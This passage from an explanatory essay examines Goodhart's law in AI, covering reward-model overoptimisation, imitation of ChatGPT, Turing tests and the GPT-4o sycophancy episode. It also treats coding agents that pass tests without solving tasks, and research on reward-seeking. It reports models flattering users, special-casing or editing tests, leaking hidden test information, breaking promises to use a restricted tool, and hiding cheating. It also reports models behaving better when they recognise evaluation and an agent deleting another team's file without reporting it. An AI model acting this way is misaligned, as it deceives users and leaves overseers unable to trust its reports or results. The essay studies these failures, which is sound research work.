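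Here quality peaks at 147 answers, and best-of-64 achieves almost all of the possible gain. The peak would be at 64 answers if α were about 3.6 times β. With a reward model worse than that, choosing from 64 answers would go past the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the peak comes where ln d = α/β − 1. OpenAI reports in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. If the formula still held at about 74 nats, the chatbot would be no better there than when it started. But a nat of divergence represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for a given improvement, and it reached a higher peak when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores.

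Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both follow a bell curve, and the noise has a third of the variance of true quality. Answers that the proxy puts 4 points above the mean should on average score 3 points above it on the gold score, because a quarter of the apparent gain is luck. Answers with higher proxy scores are therefore still better on average.

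Gao and colleagues think true quality falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may score a rambling answer highly because it is long. The scores were a reasonable guide to quality among ordinary answers, but optimisation made them unreliable. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance.

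Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a chatbot on the comparisons between answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these algorithms too. The study used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality.

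### What a synthetic gold standard cannot show

One of the test requests was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? When the program chose from ten answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, as expected from overoptimisation. But from 30,000 answers, it picked one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The pothole answer was therefore the best of the three by the experiment's own standard, though most people would presumably disagree.

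The experiment therefore measures how far a reward model departs from its source of ratings, but not whether those ratings reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite an earlier case in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Since the raters rewarded this trick, a reward model that matched their judgments perfectly would have rewarded it too.

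The proxies may also have performed better in this setting than they would with human raters. The gold model and the proxies had the same basic design, so they may have shared blind spots that differ from people's. The gold model also gave consistent ratings, unlike a group of human raters. The chatbots were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so Gao and colleagues warn against assuming that their curves will hold for much more capable systems.

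### Copying a chatbot's style

Measuring how well ratings track quality takes experiments with people. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran one as part of a study of model imitation, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. At the time, many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande and colleagues trained their own copies, starting from models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and using conversations that people had posted online.

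They then asked 71 people to compare the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without telling them which was which. The raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the copies did worse than the models they were built from:

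| | Before imitation | After imitating ChatGPT broadly | After imitating its factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. To measure the similarity in style, Gudibande and colleagues compared each copy's answers with ChatGPT's, and used a second set of ChatGPT answers to see how closely ChatGPT matched itself. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model from which the copies were made also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT on a second attempt 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the starting model to 98% for the most heavily trained copy. When asked to compare two machine learning methods, a copy gave a well-organised answer in which every point was wrong.

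This is probably because the copies had too little imitation data to learn the facts behind the answers. Copying confident answers to questions that a model can't answer may also teach it to guess. Narrower imitation, using about 6,000 short factual questions and ChatGPT's answers, closed much of the gap in the last column of the table, though some of that gain may come from learning the format of the test.

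The ratings and the factual tests used different questions, so the raters weren't necessarily wrong about 70% of what they saw. Many requests need no obscure facts, and raters can reasonably call two answers equal when they see no difference. Natural Questions accepts only exact matches, which may penalise chatty answers. But using larger underlying models improved both the ratings and the test scores, while adding more imitation data brought the style closer to the imitated model's without making the models more capable.

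Nobody had trained these copies of ChatGPT to please raters, so optimisation pressure on the ratings can't explain why raters missed the copies' errors. Quick ratings by non-experts were a poor measure of factual accuracy from the start. GPT-4 showed the same trends as a judge, and preferred ChatGPT's answers only slightly more than people did. The ratings were more informative about instruction-following, where the copies had improved. The copies also picked up ChatGPT's caution and wrote less toxic text, so a copied style can be useful in itself.

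### What passing a Turing test establishes

Raters in that study judged which answer was better, while participants in a Turing test judge which of two conversation partners is human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) give the full results of their 2025 experiment, in which students and paid online participants played 1,023 games with five-minute chats.

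| Machine | Share of games in which the judge picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21% |

The experiment included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to check that the judges weren't merely guessing. They usually recognised it, so guessing alone doesn't explain their failure to recognise GPT-4.5. The conversations lasted only five minutes, but a later experiment with 15-minute conversations gave similar results. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%.

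Passing a Turing test shows that a machine can take a stranger's place in a short text conversation without the other person reliably noticing, which has practical consequences, for example for fraud. It does not show that the machine would go unnoticed over several hours, or by experts with a reason to look closely. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told their partners to ignore previous instructions, but few people tried either tactic.

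Passing a Turing test does not show that a machine behaves as people do. Judges would have picked a perfect copy of the participants as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so it differed systematically from the people it was competing with. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so some of them would be picked over most others. That is a fair defence of calling the result a pass, but it also means that the test rewards fitting the judge's idea of a person. In this case, GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person who used slang.

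Judges in the Turing test made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They cited style more often than intelligence as the reason for their verdicts, and some took ignorance as a sign of humanity. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. GPT-4.5 usually lost when given only basic instructions, even though they told it that it was in a Turing test.

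### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

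OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

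A small change in weights can have this effect, even when neither signal becomes less accurate. Suppose a flattering remark loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 2 points on user feedback. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery lowers the total score by 0.4 points (−0.8 + 0.4), so training discourages it. With weights of 60% and 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points (−0.6 + 0.8), so training encourages it wherever it works.

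OpenAI ran its usual tests before release. The automatic evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. The trial was therefore a weak check for sycophancy, because if users reward flattery, their ratings will make a flattering model look like an improvement.

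OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some also said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company chose favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

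The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post reproducing the company's first statement, attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much attention to short-term feedback.

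OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the new signal and left everything else unchanged, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, thumbs ratings were a flawed measure even before anyone trained on them, because they favoured agreeable answers in some cases, and training amplified the flaw. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. After the episode, it added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release based on testers' impressions, even when user trials look good.

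### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models flatter users less in developers' tests, but they still do it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked Claude, the company's chatbot, for personal advice. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical case, Claude agreed that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Claude was also more likely to be sycophantic when people pushed back against its first answer.

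Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. To test the training, Anthropic gave new models the first part of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and had them continue. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim the new training caused the improvement.

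These rates also depend on what counts as sycophancy. Anthropic's classifier was itself a Claude model, and the researchers checked only a small share of its verdicts by hand. It treated willingness to disagree and praise in proportion to merit as among the signs that a response was not sycophantic. Goedecke, a commentator on AI, suspects that models are learning to flatter people who dislike open praise by disagreeing with them in a way that makes them feel clever. Goedecke has no data to support this, but a classifier that treats disagreement as a good sign could easily miss such flattery.

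Counting answers only as sycophantic or not also loses information. Suppose one model adds a compliment to a correct answer in 10% of conversations, and another endorses a dangerous plan in 10%. A pass-or-fail test could give both the same sycophancy rate, although only the second model's answers would put anyone at risk. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) instead scored 8,830 answers from three generations of Google's Gemini models on five-point scales, with separate scores for sycophancy and truthfulness.

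## Tests and automatic graders for coding agents

A user's thumbs-up can reward flattery, but developers can check directly whether a program sorts a list correctly. When they train models to write code, they therefore rely heavily on tests, which are short programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and check the results. A test for a sorting function might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the function returns 1, 2, 3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the results of checks like this as the reward.

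Tests suit training well because they are quick to run, easy to repeat and need no human judge. Many software projects already have them because programmers write them for their own use. A confident tone can raise a reward model's score, but it doesn't change a test result. However, Wang and colleagues point out that verifiable rewards are narrow because they check only the final result, not how the model reached it. Tests also cover only the inputs and properties that somebody thought to include.

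### Passing tests and writing usable software

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review of the same work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the developers' tests for that task.

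The agent passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. The researchers then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that the project could accept without substantial extra work.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
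| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The researchers estimated that the four passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work each, about a third of the time an average task had taken the original developers. These estimates are rough, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software projects.

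Cheating doesn't explain the result, because the agent could not see the tests and METR excluded attempts in which it had found the human solution online. The tests were a reasonable check of whether the code worked, but they did not cover documentation or readability, so they were an invalid measure of finished software from the start.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes to a program. Five models wrote the patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that scores patches with tests, and most of the patches had passed those tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

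They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so human review is a noisy measure too. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches approved would therefore score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were 24 points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, while others did not fix the problem or broke other code. The agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human developer would, so METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on their abilities. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

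If developers were optimising for tests at the expense of other qualities, test scores should rise faster than approval rates. Test scores did rise faster, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore good evidence that tests overstate how much of the work is usable, but weak evidence that optimisation is widening the gap.

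### Passing without solving the task

An agent that can see or change the tests can pass them by cheating. It can special-case the test inputs, for example by writing a "sorting" function that returns 1, 2, 3 whenever it receives 3, 1, 2 but can't sort anything else. It can also mark a difficult test to be skipped, or edit the test to accept any answer.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems that make such cheating easy and compares ways to detect it. A language model judge was very good at recognising clear cases, while extra tests hidden from the agents added little. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave agents longer tasks with opportunities to skip checks or tamper with the scoring. Across 13 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

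Hiding the tests does not always prevent cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model put code in its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

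### How cheating can spread

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that cheating on tests can spread to other misconduct. Højmark and colleagues, summarising this and related work, write that training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more on requests unlike those in the training. Their explanation is that the models come to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task. When a cheat earns a reward, training reinforces both the particular trick and acting against the developers' wishes.

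Wang and colleagues surveyed several studies and report that the behaviours that can follow include pretending to share the developers' aims and hiding intentions. They also report that some of these behaviours survive later safety training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

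*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* similarly found that models trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating became more willing to cheat in ways that caused serious harm and required evading oversight. But the effect depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalised cheating from one problem to another much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did.

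Anthropic tested one remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the prompt includes a sentence that permits or requests the cheat, so the model is following instructions when it cheats and earns the reward. Developers remove the sentence after training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as cutting the link between the flawed rewards and the model's behaviour in normal use. If it works, the model learns to cheat when it has permission, and has less reason to learn to defy the people who set the task.

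*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the method on an arithmetic puzzle in which a model could either find the right expression or tamper with the program that checked its answer. Two small Qwen models cheated in nearly 100% of attempts during training with the extra sentence, but almost never cheated in later tests without it.

This result concerns cheating on one puzzle, so it doesn't show whether the method prevents other misconduct. A model that cheats on nearly every training attempt also gets little practice at solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy. They cite 2026 work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common interventions can merely hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Inoculation prompting seems particularly prone to this because it deliberately ties the cheating to a cue. A user's request that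 resembles the training sentence might bring the cheating back.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is a strategy for getting a high score. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model or a set of tests during training, the scoring program in an evaluation, or a monitor that checks the model's behaviour in use. A "belief" here is information that the model acts on, whether or not it states it.

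Reward hacking and reward seeking can occur separately. A model that skips hard tests out of a narrow learned habit is reward hacking, as was the boat in CoastRunners, but it need not represent a grader. If the grader rewards honest work, a reward-seeking model will do honest work, and its output will look the same as the output of a model that follows its users' intentions. The two models can be told apart only when the grader rewards something other than what the users want.

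Researchers could create a conflict between the user's request and the grader's preference by stating that preference in the prompt. In one test, a late version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for an odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But capable models often recognise these setups. GPT-5.5 treated one as a test and wrote the code that users preferred, possibly because it expected to be graded on that choice. A model's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence, since the model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it.

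Højmark and colleagues, working at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what the models believed through further training. They generated thousands of artificial news articles, memos and textbook passages describing a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader favours one style of Python code and users favour another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences, never how an AI behaved, so that the model could not simply imitate an example.

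The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader wants A and users want B − rate of style A when the grader wants B and users want A

If a model uses style A 90% of the time both when the grader rewards it and when users want it, the gap is zero, however strong the model's overall tendency toward that style. If it uses style A 80% of the time when the grader rewards it and 30% when users want it, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

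The documents had to give the two parties explicitly opposite preferences, so that the model couldn't serve both with the same choice. In early experiments, the documents described only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

### Controls and results

The researchers used three coding style choices with no correct answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which they included as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. They gave each of the four the same number of documents and nearly the same amount of text.

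The researchers tested the measure by training three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

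A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the cheating version of Kimi K2.5. The documents had not mentioned the cheats these models had been trained to use, so the models had apparently learned something broader than specific cheats.

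The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of o3's reinforcement learning. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairings of the four parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so a general improvement in learning from documents is unlikely to explain the rise. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

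The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. An agent needed a restricted tool to finish a task, but could get access only by promising a supervisor not to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who demanded honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders demanded.

| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
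|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the larger change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. In a second task, where an agent was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

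### What an honesty test measures

The late checkpoint keeps its promise 91% of the time when it believes that honesty earns the reward, but only 13% of the time when it believes that finishing the task does. If an evaluator ran this test without knowing what the model believes about the grader, a score of 91% would be accurate for the test but a poor guide to how the model behaves when it expects different grading, or none.

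Training a model to be honest could have the same problem. If a reward-seeking model loses points for lying, it may learn only that this kind of grader checks for lies. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the model would pass them.

The early checkpoint's honesty depended much less on the grader, so the test was probably a better measure for that model. Nobody had trained o3 on this honesty test, but reinforcement learning on other tasks seems to have made the test less valid, so optimisation can weaken a metric without targeting it.

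This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on thousands of documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the models did not always recall the documents when it mattered. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the method work, so a small gap in another model could simply mean that the method had failed. They also doubt that the method will keep working on models that can detect when someone has altered their beliefs.

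### Do the newest models cheat less?

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

On 6 December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. The data come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five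 times.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. These rates are not comparable with the UK results because the tasks differ and Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average only 4%, so a low average does not rule out consistent cheating in a particular scenario.

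A low rate could mean developers have trained models to do what users want, or that the models have become better at recognising what a grader will penalise. Some evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes changes to the model's training data and to the grading used in reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the newsletter Transformer points out that the model is unusually aware of being evaluated and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

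Models can also hide their cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A grader that checked only for implausibly good results would have missed this.

The most direct evidence on the newest models comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). In a coding environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

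Without the sentence, the newer model still cheated less than the older one, so the improvement does not depend entirely on being told about the test. But the fall from 34% to 7% suggests that a model could cheat far more often elsewhere than on a benchmark it recognises. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 sometimes cheated by misreporting the numbers its own code used. These attempts had looked like grading errors, and the model had at first appeared almost perfectly honest. The author calls these findings very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days.

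A model that tries to follow instructions might also avoid shortcuts for an innocent reason, because the sentence about the benchmark suggests that the people running the test disapprove of them. Højmark and colleagues removed this ambiguity by giving the grader and users opposite preferences, but their published results cover o3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, not the models at the top of Gray Swan's table.

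## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the eight cases, a system scored well on a metric without doing what its designers wanted. The cases differ in what the metric left out, and in whether it was a poor measure from the start or became one once systems were optimised for it.

| System | Intended behaviour | Proxy | What the proxy omitted | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
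| Image classifier | Recognise what an image shows | Accuracy and similar scores | The evidence behind each label | Invalid from the start for the X-rays; optimisation may have broken it as a guide to brain-like vision |
| Language model | Write as people do | Perplexity on human text | The quality of text the model writes by itself | Invalid from the start |
| Game agent | Finish the race or work through the levels | Game score | How the agent earned its points | Optimisation probably broke it |
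| Driving model | Drive safely | Distance from a human driver's recorded choices | Recovery from the model's own mistakes | Invalid from the start |
| Chess program | Play as people of a given strength do | Share of human moves predicted | The variety of human choices | Invalid from the start |
| Household agent | Do what a person asks | Log probability of recorded actions | Which actions decide the task | Invalid from the start for comparing good agents |
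| Chatbot | Give accurate, useful answers | Human ratings and a reward model that predicts them | Errors that raters miss | Ratings were partly invalid from the start; optimisation broke the reward model |
| Coding agent | Write usable software honestly | Tests | Readability, documentation and how the agent passed | Invalid from the start for finished software; optimisation can also break tests that an agent can cheat |

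These verdicts apply only to the intended behaviour in each row, since accuracy, for example, is enough for sorting holiday photographs.

Most of the proxies that broke under optimisation were rewards. Behavioural cloning trains a model to match recorded behaviour, so the model gains nothing by inventing behaviour that no demonstrator showed. Reinforcement learning strengthens anything that scores well, including behaviour nobody had seen when they judged the metric to be sound. The imitation metrics mostly failed before optimisation, because the recordings lacked something important or the formula left it out. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and GAIL doesn't fit neatly into either group because it uses resemblance to the demonstrations as a reward.

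### How valid proxies break

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" only when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Their four variants therefore describe how a valid proxy fails, and don't cover metrics that were invalid from the start.

In the regressional variant, choosing the highest scorer also selects for lucky errors, so the winner is usually worse than its score. DeepMind's team risked this when it compared over 500 household agents on its test suite. If 500 agents all had a true success rate of 60% and each made 1,600 independent attempts, the luckiest would score about 64%.

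In the extremal variant, optimisation reaches situations where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the proxy was a simplification that fitted only the range people had observed. Reward models for chatbots probably fail this way when optimisation produces answers unlike any in their training data. In other cases the relationship changes at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The Q*bert agent crossed such a boundary when it scored near a million through a bug, since scores in the thousands had reflected how well an agent played. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they act in, points out that these sharp changes make extremal effects harder to anticipate than regressional ones.

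The causal variant occurs when someone acts on a correlation without changing what produced it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's answer length. Informative answers may tend to be longer and better, so a reward model learns to score length highly. Selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no more informative. In their experiments this would look much like a regressional effect, so one can't tell the two apart from the score curves alone.

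The adversarial variant requires a second party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras. The closest match among the cases is GPT-5.6 Sol, which submitted code that revealed information about hidden tests. AI labs would be a human example if they adjusted their models' probabilities to stay within a perplexity limit.

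These variants often occur together. A single chatbot answer can score highest because a chance error in the reward model favors it, because it is long, and because it is unlike anything in the training data.

### When stricter selection still helps

The simplest model of a regressional effect treats a score as true value plus error. Suppose the two are independent, average zero and follow bell curves with equal spread. An item that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 1.5, because value and error are equally likely sources of a high score. In general,

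expected true value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

Stricter selection therefore keeps improving the result, as it did with the noisy reward model in the chatbot case, but here the result improves half as fast as the scores.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here the correction halves every score, which makes expectations realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged. When some scores are more reliable than others, the correction can change which item is chosen. If a second item scores 2.5 but its error has a quarter of the variance, its expected value is 2.5 × 1 / 1.25 = 2, which is higher than the first item's 1.5.

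The score becomes worse at ranking the items that remain after selection. When true value and error have equal spreads, the score's correlation with true value is 0.71 among all items but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. The leading driving models and the better household agents were hard to rank for a similar reason.

Value and error may also be related. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the bell-curve model to this case:

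expected true value ≈ score × (variance of value + covariance) / variance of score

The covariance of value and error is negative if errors tend to be high where value is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that stricter selection still raises value without limit as long as value varies more than error. If error varies more, selection can lower value. For example, with variances of 1 for value and 4 for error, and a covariance of −1.5, the variance of the score is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 and the multiplier is −0.25. But in that example the score and the value were negatively correlated before any selection, so the metric was already invalid.

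### When stricter selection does harm

These reassuring results depend on extreme errors being very rare. Under a bell curve, errors above five standard deviations are about 4,700 times rarer than errors above three. Some quantities, such as city sizes, have heavier tails, so extreme values are much more common. If the chance of an error above x is proportional to x^−2.5, a pattern called a power law, errors above 5 are only 3.6 times rarer than errors above 3.

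Suppose we have a large set of items, half of them good (value 1) and half bad (value 0), and keep only those that reach a minimum score. The errors in the scores follow either a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 or a power law with a minimum of 1.

| Minimum score | Good items kept, bell-curve error | Good items kept, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 85% |
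| 3 | 94% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 64% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 57% |

A good item scores 10 if its error is 9, and a bad item scores 10 if its error is 10. When the error distribution has a heavy tail, these two errors are almost equally likely, so a very high score is poor evidence of quality. Raising the minimum score above 2 makes the selection worse, though never worse than picking at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a similar result for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. With power-law error, as selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected items rises, then falls sharply to what it would be without selection. They derive a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% is risky. Keeping only the top 1%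 would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Few real metrics could meet that standard, but it is this strict partly because value in the model has an upper limit. In another example, where value can also be extreme, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the harmful effect only when selection keeps no more than about one item in four million. If value has a heavier tail than error, selection stays useful however strict it is.

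Selecting by score can do worse than choosing at random only if value and error are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where low-value items are the most likely to have huge errors. The average value is 1 before selection and, in one version of the model, about 0.0001 among items scoring above 100. In a case constructed by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, value falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value.

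In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply these proofs to general-purpose AI. They call the effect weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful, and argue that strong effects are a plausible default. A proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit optimisation.

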